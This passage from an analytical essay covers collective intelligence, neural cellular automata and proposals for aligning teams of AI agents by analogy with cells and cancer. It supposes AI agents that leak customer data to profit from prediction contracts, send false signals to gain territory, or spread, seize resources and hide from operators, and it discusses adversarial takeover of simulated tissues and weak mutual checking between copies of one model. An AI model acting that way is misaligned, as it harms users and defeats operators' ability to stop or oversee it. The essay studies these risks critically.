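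Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at OpenAI, likewise wants a "scale-free" theory that holds at every level, from the subagents of one mind to whole countries. He objects that active inference treats an agent's parts as cooperating with each other but the agent as strategic towards outsiders, which privileges one level over the others. The standard theory of rational choice has a different problem. Under common assumptions, a group that becomes a single rational agent must maximise a weighted average of what its members want. If two members each want as much cake as possible, the group gives it all to the one with the greater weight. If their weights are equal, the group is indifferent to who gets the cake, so a tiny incentive could change its choice.

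The cell that expected to divide also behaved in an all-or-nothing way, always dividing when *w* was below 0.75 and never when it was above. Weighted sums also reward exaggeration if agents report their own confidence, because claiming to be 99% sure gives an agent more influence than admitting to 90%. Ngo therefore looks for procedures in which members do best by acting honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. Ngo proposes, as a rough sketch, that subagents settle their predictions through markets, plans through auctions and values through votes.

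A reviewer of Kulveit's essay was not fully convinced that the hierarchical view is important, but agreed that alignment researchers need to know when a system of agents counts as a single agent. The reviewer suggests that we can attribute an intention to a choice if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. We can attribute an intention to each player, who may, for example, believe that the other will exploit any predictable choice. But we can't attribute one to the pair, because if they jointly preferred one result, they could simply choose it.

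## Simulated tissues and neural cellular automata

Researchers have no general theory of agents made of agents, but they can build a collective in software, record every signal and damage it as often as they like. Many use a neural cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that all update using the same small learned neural network, which takes only the states of nearby cells as input. The designer supplies only a picture of the finished body, whereas Friston and colleagues wrote a body plan into their eight simulated cells.

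### One rule for every cell

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained cells to grow from a single seed into a small picture, such as a lizard about 40 cells across. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour and a fourth, alpha, gives its opacity. The other 12 have no assigned meaning, so training can turn them into something like chemical signals. A cell is mature if its alpha is above 0.1.

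Each step of growth has four parts:

1. The cell reads its own 16 numbers and measures how steeply each one changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the 3 × 3 block around it. This gives 48 numbers.
2. The shared network, which has about 8,000 parameters, turns these 48 numbers into 16 proposed changes to the cell's state.
3. The cell applies the changes with a probability of 50%. Cells therefore update at random times and need no common clock.
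4. The program resets a cell to zero if neither it nor any of its neighbours is mature.

Suppose the three cells on a cell's right have an alpha of 1 and the rest of the block has an alpha of 0. The horizontal measurement multiplies the right-hand column by 1, 2 and 1 and the left-hand column by −1, −2 and −1, then adds the products to get 4. The vertical measurement is 0 because the top and bottom rows cancel. Together these results show that the cell is at the left edge of something solid. All the cells measure along the same horizontal and vertical directions, and when the researchers rotated the sensors, the whole lizard grew at an angle.

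To train the network, the researchers start with one seed cell, run the grid for between 64 and 96 steps, and compare the result with the target picture:

loss = Σ (final value − target value)²

The sum covers the colour and alpha of every cell but ignores the 12 hidden numbers. An algorithm then works backwards through all the steps to find how each parameter affected the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training uses the target picture only to calculate the loss. A trained cell has no copy of the picture, and nothing in the grid compares the current lizard with the target.

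### Why growth does not guarantee repair

Cells trained in this way grew the right picture, but afterwards some patterns died out, some kept growing, and a few were nearly stable. The loss had measured the grid only between steps 64 and 96 of growth from a seed. Training had never included a lizard at step 500 or one with half its body missing, so it had not shaped the rule's response to either. Two rules that grow equally good lizards may therefore respond differently to the loss of a tail, with one regrowing it and the other letting the whole body dissolve.

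Mordvintsev and colleagues made the patterns last by keeping a pool of 1,024 grids, all initially seeds. In each round, the program draws a batch from the pool, replaces the worst grid with a new seed, runs the cells, adjusts the network and puts the results back. Later rounds start from grids that have already run for a long time, including malformed ones, so the rule gets better at returning them to the target.

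The lizard then regrew missing parts quite well without any training on damage, but other patterns did not. To make repair more reliable, the researchers also erased a random circle from each of the three best grids in a batch of eight. The resulting cells could recover from kinds of damage not used in training, such as a missing rectangle.

The trained lizard passes several of biologists' tests for an anatomical goal. It restores missing parts, reaches the same form from different starting points and stops growing when it is complete. It therefore has a set point, but no cell or group of cells measures how far the body is from it. Natural selection among animals that often survived injuries could likewise produce a local rule that regrows a limb, with no stored picture of the limb.

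*Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that pool training is enough for an automaton that makes one texture to learn to repair it, but an automaton that makes several must also be damaged during training. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) tested recovery from missing blocks of up to 10 by 10 pixels, noise on up to 25% of pixels, and up to 500 scattered missing pixels.

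Cells can also learn to detect damage explicitly. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), each cell in a three-dimensional shape had to report whether a neighbour was damaged and in which of six directions. Accuracy was above 90% for every type of shape tested, and the same system could rebuild a shape from a few seed cells. These cells are more like a thermostat than the lizard's cells are, because they produce an error signal.

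### Steering what the cells build

A designer can sometimes get a different result without training a new collective. In *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (2023), a signal in the seed cell determined the shape and colour of the pattern, and later signals from outside could repeatedly change the colour of the fully grown pattern. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) used a second network that converted a chosen goal into numbers and added them to the hidden state of every living cell at every step. This could turn one image into another or control how a pattern moved.

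Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, changed the rule itself. They looked for a small adjustment to a network of about 12,400 parameters that would make a picture of a fish wider or taller. They required the change to each of the network's two tables of weights to be the product of one column and one row of numbers, so the adjustment needs only 320 numbers, or 2.6% of the network's parameter count. Its strength is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the size changes, so the adjustment that doubles the fish's width halves it when the sign is reversed.

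The researchers trained one adjustment for width and another for height, using fish between 25 and 49 pixels in each direction. The adjustments also worked outside that range. They worked without further training on other pictures too, including a lizard and a fire extinguisher. Reusing them this way required all the pictures' rules to share a base network, which the researchers had trained on 120 pictures together. Two networks trained separately may use their hidden numbers differently, so an adjustment for one could be meaningless in the other.

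Hartl and Montero's team also looked for an adjustment that would enable repair in automata that lacked it, but found none that worked generally. So a designer may be able to resize what a collective builds with a simple change to the shared rule, but still have to train the collective to repair it.

### Solving puzzles with local signals

Researchers have also given these automata problems with right and wrong answers. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI set shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) used each puzzle's examples to train update rules. *ARC-NCA* (2025) took a similar approach and solved 12.9% of 262 puzzles, according to *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026).

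Etcheverry and colleagues went much further, although their puzzle set was different. They compared their automata with other systems that refine an answer over many steps:

| Task | Automaton's parameters | Automaton's score | Other system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes of 201 × 201 cells | 10,000 | 100% | 74.0% (DeepThink) |
| Very hard Sudoku, one run | 603,000 | 75.6% | 87.3% (PTRM) |
| Very hard Sudoku, best of many runs | 603,000 | 92.7% | 98.8% (PTRM) |
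| ARC-AGI-1, two guesses | 3.5 million | 48.8% | 60.1% (LoopViT, small version) |

The maze automaton trained for three minutes on mazes of 9 by 9 cells, and the largest test mazes had about 500 times that area. Activity spreads along all the paths at once, then retreats from the dead ends until only the solution remains. When the researchers erased patches of a large maze partway through, the cells repaired them and finished solving the maze. The repair took about half as many cell updates when cells with confident outputs updated less often.

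In one hard Sudoku, the cells reached a nearly correct grid by step 60, were breaking more rules by step 116, and had the right answer by step 250. Under Watson's proposed measure, accepting such a temporary setback is a sign of collective intelligence. Randomly timed cell updates may partly explain this behaviour, since Sudoku automata generalised worse when all their cells updated together.

A trained automaton runs without a central controller, but its cells learn to cooperate through centralised training. The training algorithm calculates one loss for the whole grid and sends corrections back through every cell. When Etcheverry and colleagues ran a Sudoku many times, they also chose the final answer centrally, by averaging the confidence of all the cells in each run.

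### Altered cells and trust in neighbours

Cells in the same automaton can follow different rules. In an earlier automaton, cells arranged in the shape of a handwritten digit exchange signals until they all classify the shape as the same digit. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) left most of these cells unchanged and trained a minority to make the whole group classify the shape as an eight. They then tried to change the growing lizard in a similar way.

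The altered cells in that study stayed where the researchers put them. In *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022) let altered cells multiply and replace the originals. Some experiments used patterns that normally decay, so the altered cells had to take over before the pattern fell apart.

| Collective | Intended change | Altered cells at the start | Result |
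|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Answer "eight" | 10%, and often only 1% | Usually succeeded |
| Lizard | Lose its tail | 10% | Tail lost or shortened, or body unstable |
| Lizard | Turn red | 10% | No effect |
| Lizard | Turn red | 60% | Turned red, then became unstable |
| Lizard, altered cells multiply | Turn red or lose its tail | Four cells | Succeeded |
| Decaying lizard, altered cells multiply | Stop decaying | Nine cells | Succeeded |
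| Decaying butterfly, altered cells multiply | Stop decaying | 3% | Succeeded |
| Decaying firework, altered cells multiply | Stop decaying | About 50% | Succeeded |

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit's cells are easier to mislead because they have to rely on distant information. If a 1 becomes a 7, the area around the cells in the downstroke may not change, so those cells can detect the new digit only through signals that their neighbours pass on. The lizard's cells never have to become part of anything else, so they can safely ignore unusual signals. Randazzo and colleagues suspect that cells trained to grow many patterns would be easier to sway than those that grow only a lizard.

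If this explanation is right, a collective can't remove the risk by making its members trust each other less, because they would also become slower to respond to real changes. Randazzo and colleagues recommend a balance between checking where messages come from and letting parts merge freely. Levin's unmarked signals are at the free-merging end of this range, since the receiving cell can't tell whose signal it is. Cavuoti and colleagues' cells faced a similar difficulty, because they sensed the combined alpha of both cell types and had no direct way to tell the types apart.

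Identity markers might help keep simulated tissues stable. *Identity Increases Stability in Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) placed seeds at different times and distances from one another, and gave each cell a seventeenth number as an identity marker, which increased stability. Such a marker would be less useful against altered cells that could copy it. Some tumours similarly avoid the immune system by changing the proteins they display.

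The takeovers show that collectives are vulnerable, but not that their members tend to rebel. Cavuoti and colleagues' altered cells spread because their training rewarded them for it. They never replaced the original cells until the researchers added a penalty for every original cell that remained.

### From a cell's energy to a striped tissue

*The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) used simulated evolution to test whether cells that only need to stay alive could evolve into a tissue with a goal of its own. The tissue had to form Wolpert's French flag pattern on a grid with a fixed number of cells.

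A cell's colour depends on how much of a signalling molecule it contains. It is red below 5 units, white between 5 and 10, and blue above 10. A network in each cell controls the cell's gap junctions and how much of the molecule it passes to its neighbours. The cell can also send out a "stress" molecule or another that reduces stress. Neither molecule directly changes a cell's colour, and evolution determines whether the cells use them.

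Each cell needs energy to survive and uses some whenever it changes colour. It receives more energy when the whole tissue matches the flag more closely. Every cell in a tissue has the same network, and the program mutates the networks and selects those whose tissues do best.

The tissues evolved to form the flag and used stress signals to do so. They also recovered from disturbances and remained stable for long periods, although the researchers had selected for neither. Some tissues suddenly rearranged themselves long after they had settled. The researchers had not expected this, so they looked for it in regenerating planarians and observed something very similar. The similarity makes the model more interesting, but sudden changes in a worm could have many other causes.

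Describing the cells' goal as "staying alive" understates how much help they had with the tissue's goal. One of the network's 11 inputs was the difference between the size of the cell's connected group and the correct size of a stripe. In a tissue of 90 cells, each stripe should have 30, so a cell in a connected group of 24 would receive an error of 20%. The cell's energy also depended on how well the whole tissue did.

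This feedback may explain why these tissues recovered without selection for repair, while many of Mordvintsev and colleagues' patterns did not. The striped tissue's cells receive a score throughout their lives, whereas the lizard's cells receive none after training. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the stripe-size input and giving every cell a constant supply of energy. If the tissues then stopped recovering, the feedback was probably what had made recovery possible.

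### Sharing stress

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin proposed that stress, meaning the distance between a system's present state and its set point, is a form of cognitive glue. If stress molecules leak from a cell into its neighbours, the neighbours become stressed too, and can relieve their own stress by helping to solve the first cell's problem.

*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024) tested the idea on grids of black and white cells that had to form a smiling face. A cell is stressed if it is in the wrong place. Correctly placed cells detect stressed neighbours and send out a signal that weakens with distance and attracts stressed cells of the colour needed there. But a moving cell cannot push a correctly placed cell out of position.

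Suppose a row should read black, white, white, white but starts as white, white, white, black. The cells at the two ends are stressed, and the two in the middle are not. The black cell needs to reach the other end, but the middle cells block it. If the black cell can share its stress with the middle cells, they open a passage, and the cells at the ends can change places.

Shreesha and Levin compared three kinds of embryo:

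| Embryo | Can cells move? | Can cells share stress? |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-sharing | Yes | Yes |
| First control | Yes | No |
| Second control | No | No |

In each generation, the simulation kept the 10% of embryos whose developed form was closest to the target face, then mutated them by swapping random pairs of cells. Populations whose cells shared stress reached the target faster, and their cells moved more and influenced cells further away. An outside observer could not work out the target from the pattern of stress during development, so a designer who monitored only such signals might not know what a collective was building.

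The first control makes this a useful test, because it separates the effect of sharing stress from that of movement. But the program tells each cell whether it is in the right place, so no cell can report false stress to make other cells let it through. The middle cells also lose nothing by opening a passage, because the moving cell goes through them without displacing them. Shreesha and Levin accurately describe the result as cooperation without built-in altruism, but this situation doesn't require altruism. The test would be harder if opening a passage used up energy and evolution could change how much stress a cell reported.

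### Conflicts the models leave out

In all the successful collectives, a designer chose the goal, whether it was to form a lizard, a flag or a face. The models show how parts can serve a whole's goal using only local information. That is an achievement in part-whole alignment, but it leaves open how the parts could agree on a goal.

Hartl and colleagues' *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space* describes the parts of living systems as having individual agendas that a higher-level objective aligns or constrains. The lizard's cells have no such agendas. Their rule exists only because it produced a good lizard, and a cell gains nothing from having more descendants. A pattern that grows without limit may look like a tumour, but no cell has cheated, because all the cells are still following their rule in conditions it wasn't trained for.

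Pio-Lopez and Bischof's cells can run out of energy, but a cell that hoarded energy could not spread its own version of the network, because the program selects whole tissues and gives every cell in a tissue the same network. A single-cell bottleneck gives the cells of a body a similar shared interest, but the simulated case is more extreme because no mutations occur during the body's life. A team made from copies of one language model would also start with a shared rule, but its members could still receive conflicting instructions.

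Conflict does occur in Petri Dish automata, in which several separate networks share a grid and keep learning as they run. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) traces these automata to 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues. In *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), the networks compete for territory using numbers in each cell that represent attack and defence. Each network proposes a change to the cell, and the program blends the proposals by applying the softmax function to the networks' strengths there. For example, strengths of 2 and 1 give two networks 73% and 27% of the influence. The networks can gain at one another's expense, but they have no common body to maintain.

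An experiment could combine the two kinds of model by scoring each network on its own territory plus *w* times the quality of a picture that all the networks build together. At a high *w*, the networks would have nearly the same goal, and at zero they would only compete. Lowering *w* step by step would show how low it could go before the networks failed to maintain the picture. Researchers could then let the cells share stress and test whether the networks maintained the picture at a lower *w*, or whether some learned to send false stress signals to gain territory.

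## Proposals to align AI collectives as bodies align cells

The simulated cells that build a lizard have nothing to gain by abandoning it. AI agents might, because their training or instructions can give them conflicting goals. Several authors argue that designers can still keep such agents working together by borrowing mechanisms from the body. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

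1. A body is a collective of agents.
2. Certain mechanisms keep those agents serving the body.
3. Cancer occurs when those mechanisms fail.
4. AI collectives resemble bodies in the respects that make the mechanisms work.
5. Therefore, similar mechanisms would help to align AI collectives.

The first premise is plausible if an agent is anything that maintains a set point. The second and third are harder to satisfy together, because the mechanism that holds a healthy body together must also be the one that fails in cancer. Gap junctions fit only partly, since they also protect some tumours. The fourth premise depends on the mechanism. If cells cooperate mainly because they share genes, AI agents need an equivalent of shared genes, but a good messaging system might be enough if cells cooperate mainly because they exchange signals. Even if all four premises are true, designers have a reason to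 try a mechanism but can't be sure it will work.

### Prices as signals between agents

Lyons and colleagues propose using prices to align AI collectives. They treat misalignment as the presence of externalities, the economic term for costs that one party imposes on another without the other's agreement.

Suppose Alice's loud parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. Bob could pay her $15 to stop, which would leave each of them $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 to Alice and cost Bob only $10, he won't offer enough and the parties will continue. Lyons and colleagues argue that economists who assume perfect rationality must then say that Bob has chosen the noise, because he considered every alternative and found it too expensive. By the same reasoning, Bob chooses the orbit of Mars, so under this theory nobody suffers a harm they didn't choose.

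Lyons and colleagues use the cognitive light cone to define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its light cone, so the agent cannot regulate it. For example, carbon monoxide is an externality for someone without a detector. A storm need not be one for a householder who has insurance, even though the householder can't stop it.

Prices can bring distant events inside an agent's light cone. If someone's bread goes mouldy and they buy another loaf, the price rises slightly and other shoppers buy a little less. They respond to a stranger's problem without knowing about it, much as a cell responds to calcium from its neighbour that carries no mark of its origin. Bakers profit from the sale without feeling the customer's relief, as cells in a rat's paw benefit from food that reaches the gut.

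Lyons and colleagues see a parallel between cancer and markets where prices leave something out. If a factory can pollute a river for free, its owners produce too much, ignore distant effects and may eventually ruin the water the factory needs. They need not be unusually selfish, because no signal makes the damage their problem. A tax on pollution or a merger with the fishery downstream would supply that signal.

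AI agents could use prices in the same way. If they had to pay for computing time, an agent with an urgent job would bid up the price, and others would postpone less urgent work. The proposal is strongest here because the agents need not share values or understand one another's tasks. Lyons and colleagues conclude that alignment is mainly an engineering problem of making the effects of actions visible to the larger system, and that asking whether an agent in isolation is aligned is meaningless.

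There is some evidence that alignment depends on the system as well as on its members. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of aligned models with single models on 12 consultancy and software tasks. The teams produced more useful but more misaligned solutions, so aligning each member is not enough. But the comparison also requires a measure of how well aligned a single model is, so it can't be meaningless to ask whether a single model is aligned.

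### What prices leave undecided

Bargaining can determine how noisy the street is, but not who should pay. Bob pays Alice only if she has a right to hold parties, and she must pay him if he has a right to quiet. Lyons and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they regard misalignment as reciprocal. They would attribute it to humans or to AI systems, whichever makes alignment cheapest to improve. But changing people's habits might be cheap and still be wrong, so designers have to settle some questions of value before they rely on prices.

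The definition of an externality also works poorly for extortion. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down the shop has brought the risk of fire under control, as the insured householder has with the storm, so the fire is no longer an externality. Yet the gang and the shopkeeper are hardly aligned. Lyons and colleagues could count the threat itself as the externality, but they can't tell which offers are threats from the size of the shopkeeper's light cone.

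Their most ambitious idea is an "alignment compiler", which they model on a proposal for central banks. Suppose a bank wants the total value of a country's output to grow by 5% a year. People trade contracts that pay more if growth is higher. Each purchase makes the bank act to slow growth, and each sale makes it act to speed growth up. Trading settles when people expect growth of 5%, so the bank can reach its target without a detailed model of the economy. Lyons and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trade similar contracts on outcomes that people want, and that these trades would reveal what people must do to get the agents to cooperate. They expect the answers to be honest because markets induce traders to reveal what they believe.

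That incentive weakens if a trader can cause the outcome. For example, a contract might cost five cents and pay $1 if a company's AI agents leak customer data this year. An agent able to leak the data could buy 100,000 contracts for $5,000, leak the data and make a $95,000 profit. If each purchase automatically triggered a concession to the agents, an agent could also buy contracts to get concessions. A single AI agent may be able to change the outcome of a small team's work, which is much easier than changing a national economy.

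### Freedom for the parts

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) proposes delegation as the mechanism. A drone swarm can carry on after losing a drone if each drone negotiates with its neighbours, but if one drone plans the whole swarm's movements, the swarm fails when that drone breaks. Armies follow a similar principle in "mission command", where headquarters sets the aim and the units closest to the situation decide how to achieve it. Bennett argues that bodies adapt efficiently because their cells and tissues adapt too, whereas most AI systems adapt only in the upper layers of their software, which runs on fixed hardware.

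Bennett formalizes this by describing a system as a stack of layers. Each layer has a vocabulary, a finite list of statements that can be true of it. A policy is a set of these statements that the layer is committed to. Its completions are all the sets of statements that contain the policy and can be true together, including the policy itself. A policy's "weakness" is the number of its completions, so a weaker policy leaves more options open.

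Suppose an AI agent's vocabulary has two compatible statements, "edits the code" and "runs the tests". A policy of editing the code has two completions, one that adds running the tests and one that doesn't. A policy with no commitments has four, because it can add either statement, both or neither.

Each completion provides at most one statement for the vocabulary of the layer above. Bennett uses this to prove the "Law of the Stack":

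ε + |O| ≤ 2<sup>|Ext(π)|</sup>

Here |Ext(π)| is the weakness of the lower layer's policy π, and |O| is the number of correct outputs for the upper layer's task. The utility, ε, is the number of completions of the weakest correct upper policy minus |O|. The left side is therefore the most options a correct upper policy can leave open. The proof is by counting, since *n* statements can form at most 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. If the lower policy has two completions, the upper layer has at most four combinations, so it cannot perform a task with six correct outputs. If the lower policy has four completions, the upper layer has up to 16 combinations and might succeed.

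The theorem assumes that vocabularies are finite, that the upper layer's vocabulary comes entirely from the policy below, and that each layer has at least one correct policy. It does not assume that the layers are alive, so it would apply to any AI system that fits these definitions.

However, the limit rises so quickly that a lower policy with 20 completions allows more than a million combinations in the upper layer. The limit therefore matters only when the lower layer is very rigid. Bennett concludes that greater utility in the upper layer requires a weaker policy in the lower layer, but this follows only if the upper layer has already reached its limit. Weakness also counts harmful options along with harmless ones, so allowing an agent to delete the backups makes its policy weaker.

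Bennett also connects the theorem to active inference. If all the futures in which a system remains viable are equally probable, minimising variational free energy means keeping as many of them open as possible. If there are 1,024 such futures and the lower policy has four completions, the upper layer can keep at most 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 futures open, so its free energy is at least log<sub>2</sub>(1,024) − 4 = 6 bits. This result depends on the equal probabilities, because a system that strongly preferred a few of those futures might do better to give up the others.

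### Too much constraint or too little connection

Bennett's account of cancer-like failure uses the same idea of shrinking options. Suppose three agents must release a program on the same day. The first can do Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, the second Tuesday or Wednesday, and the third Wednesday or Thursday. Only Wednesday works for all three. If a manager bans Wednesday releases, the three have no shared day left, though the first two could still release together on Tuesday and the third alone on Thursday.

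Bennett calls a group with no shared policy "over-constrained" and any subset that still has a shared policy a "splinter". Anything an over-constrained group does violates the constraints of at least one member. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and Bennett calls it a formal analogue of cancer rather than a claim about biology. The analogy covers the loss of a shared policy but not a tumour's growth at the expense of its host.

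Levin attributes cancer to cells having too little connection to the body, so his remedy is to restore their signals. Bennett instead thinks the parts face too many demands and would remove some of those demands. In the release example, better communication would only help the agents discover sooner that they have no day in common. But if Wednesday were still available and the agents didn't know one another's schedules, they would need communication, and removing rules would not help. The two problems can also occur together, and Bennett accepts that cancer cells in a body have become isolated from the collective's shared information.

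Biological cancer often involves too little constraint, as when a defective TP53 gene lets damaged cells survive. A healthy body survives partly because it severely limits its cells. This is a reason not to apply Bennett's theorem to bodies as a general recommendation for looser control, though it doesn't refute the theorem.

The parts also need a reason to choose a common policy. In the earlier game between two cells, both could have shared a policy of staying quiet, but neither would choose it without an extra rule that penalised division. Bennett expects parts with more freedom to have less incentive to splinter, but the formal model does not include incentives.

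Bennett's advice has become more cautious. The 2025 version recommends delegating control as far as possible in adverse conditions. The latest version recommends the weakest constraints that still produce the intended behaviour, and acknowledges that deciding which constraints are necessary involves value judgements.

Researchers could compare the two diagnoses by varying the rules and the communication in a team of AI agents separately:

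| | Only the rules the task needs | Many additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Little communication | Levin's account predicts failure, Bennett's does not | Both predict failure |
| Full communication | Both predict success | Bennett's account predicts failure, Levin's does not |

The two mixed cases would be the most informative. If teams failed in both, designers would have to provide enough communication and avoid unnecessary rules.

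### Softmax and organic alignment

Softmax, a company founded in San Francisco by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, proposes that agents learn to share goals. Its *Align to flourish* defines "organic alignment" as what happens when members of an interdependent group adopt the group's flourishing as a common goal. Liver and muscle cells do different work, but on this view they share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy.

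Softmax contrasts organic alignment with "hierarchical alignment", in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and this failure becomes more likely as the system becomes more intelligent. Softmax expects organic alignment to improve with intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is better at learning its role. This is the strongest argument for organic alignment, since it addresses systems that know more than the people who give them orders. Shear has acknowledged that organic alignment can fail in its own way, which he compares to cancer. He compares failures of hierarchical alignment to coups.

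Softmax studies the process with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards while adapting to one another. It plans to begin with small groups in simple, game-like worlds. If the members learn to align, each group should become a larger and more capable agent. These larger agents would then train together and form still larger ones, until they were capable enough to enter organic alignment with humans. At each stage, Softmax hopes to improve a mathematical theory of how groups align.

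*Align to flourish* sets out this plan but reports no results. Softmax's *Media* lists a July 2025 technical talk on using reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation, followed by several podcast interviews. Softmax's *Essays and research* includes *Red Button, Blue Button*, an April 2026 piece by Yatharth Agarwal about teaching AI to "supercooperate". In October 2026 Bloomin and Shear added an essay on where trust in AI systems comes from and a survey of the main approaches to alignment. Softmax now also runs a platform for "coworlds", games in which AI agents compete and receive grades. Outside developers can build these games. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes the company as an independent research lab and says the purpose of all its work is organic alignment.

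The plan's main weakness is that the agents first learn to serve groups of agents, and humans join only after those groups have become powerful. A group can flourish at the expense of outsiders, as a criminal gang does, and humans are outsiders until the last stage. Softmax could reduce this risk by including people, or at least their interests, in the smallest groups from the start.

Greater intelligence also helps an agent align itself only if the agent wants to. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation, understanding a partner better did not help the pair while the agents also pursued private targets. Interdependence between AI agents and people may not last as the agents become more capable and need people less, whereas a liver cell can't leave the body and prosper.

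Bodies also combine what Softmax calls organic alignment, which it contrasts with hierarchy, with policing. Cells find their roles by responding to one another, but immune cells also kill abnormal ones. If the analogy holds, a team of AI agents would need policing as well as shared goals.

### Why machines do not get cancer

In *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, Moreddu and Levin (2025) argue that today's robots and computers cannot develop anything like cancer, because their intelligence exists at one level and their parts are passive. A transistor can break, but it can't pursue its own goal. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* adds that engineers design machines this way deliberately. They use abstraction layers, which hide the details of one level from the next, and error-correcting codes, so that the upper levels can rely on the parts below.

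Both papers treat the passivity of these parts as a limitation. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* recommends building machines from semi-autonomous components, as bodies are built from cells. This would remove the passivity that the paper credits with protecting machines from "robot cancer". The paper also warns that such a collective must constantly shape its parts' rewards and information so that they benefit the whole by pursuing their own goals.

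Moreddu and Levin go further and suggest that engineers imitate some of cancer's abilities:

| What tumours do | Proposed use | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant tissues | Sensors form temporary networks if the central server fails | Tasks multiply out of control |
| Attract new blood vessels | Devices borrow energy or bandwidth from others | Devices drain their neighbours |
| Hide from the immune system | Security software keeps changing to mislead attackers | Attackers use the same methods |
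| Mutate rapidly | Programs alter their own settings as conditions change | Programs become unstable |

These designs make most sense for a machine that must survive without help, such as a planetary rover that redistributes its power and computing after a panel fails. But Moreddu and Levin do not build or test such a system. They also note that fewer than 0.01% of circulating tumour cells colonise distant organs, so a network that copied this process closely would waste most of its effort. The more basic problem for alignment is that a tumour's resilience protects it from the body, and a program that spreads, takes resources and hides would be equally hard for its operators to stop. Designers of an AI collective therefore have more reason to study how to block these abilities than how to copy them.

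Passive parts do not protect a computer from every cancer-like failure either. A program that only starts copies of itself, each of which does the same, can use up a computer's resources until other programs stop working. This uncontrolled growth resembles cancer, though it is not cancer in Levin's sense because no part has abandoned a larger goal. In Cavuoti and colleagues' experiments, altered cells also took over a simulated lizard even though every cell was very simple.

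These observations give designers some reason to prefer simple parts, because a simple part can't form a plan against the whole. But a team of simple tools still needs something to direct it. If one capable agent directs it, the team has good part-whole alignment almost by default, and whether the team is good for people depends on that agent's goals. The team also has the weakness of Bennett's swarm with a single leader.

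The choice is easier if designers separate capability from autonomy. A chess program plays better than any person but can't decide to do something else. Similarly, bodies let specialised cells do complex work but limit how often those cells can divide. An AI agent could be excellent at finding faults in software without being allowed to start copies of itself or acquire more computing power. These limits would remove some of the options that Bennett's theorem counts, but few that the agent needs for its work. An agent that repairs unforeseen faults on a distant spacecraft would need more freedom than one that translates manuals.

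## Whether the analogy holds for AI agents

The freedom an AI agent can safely have depends partly on whether the mechanisms that restrain cells would also restrain it. Researchers can now study this directly, because companies increasingly use teams of agents built on language models. These agents differ from cells in ways that weaken some lessons from the body and strengthen others.

### Cells and language-model agents

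| | Cells in a body | Agents in a team | Effect on lessons from the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common origin | Clones | Often copies of one model | Strengthens those about dividing work, weakens those about mutual checking |
| Channel | Mostly ions and molecules | Mostly text | Weakens reconnection, strengthens policing |
| History of selection | Selection acted on whole bodies | Developers mostly train models singly | Weakens the expectation of cooperation |
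| Expendability | Most can die harmlessly | Operators can restart them | Strengthens policing |
| Deception and planning | Neither | Both | Weakens those that rely on honest signals |

Under Hamilton's rule, a cell that dies for its clones can still leave more copies of its genes. Copies of a language model have the same parameters, so they behave similarly, but they don't have a common interest because one copy gains nothing comparable when another succeeds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that debating teams of identical models had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more often failed to correct their mistakes.

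*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) shows why similar agents are poor at checking each other's work. The benefit of a second check is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' errors. Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a reviewer has a blind spot in 10% of tasks. If these failures are independent, a mistake gets through in 1% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 5.5%, and with perfect correlation it is 10%, so the reviewer catches nothing. Immune cells share a genome with the cells they check, but they can detect a cancer cell because it has changed. When two copies of a model make the same mistake, there is no such difference to detect.

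The communication channel matters because calcium entering a cell through a gap junction acts on it directly, whereas an agent has to read a message, understand it and act on it. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, had pairs of agents work on the same program. The agents usually wrote to each other about the right things, but they often read messages too late or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. But text messages can include the sender's name, and they leave a record that a supervisor can search.

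Naming the sender can also cause problems. When one agent took over from another, it overwrote earlier work in 15% of handovers if it saw only the current program, and in 30% if it also saw the history of who had changed what. Transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes built on the same code as if it had always been there. This fits Levin's argument that a cell treats an unmarked signal as its own, although the history also made it easier for agents to restore old versions.

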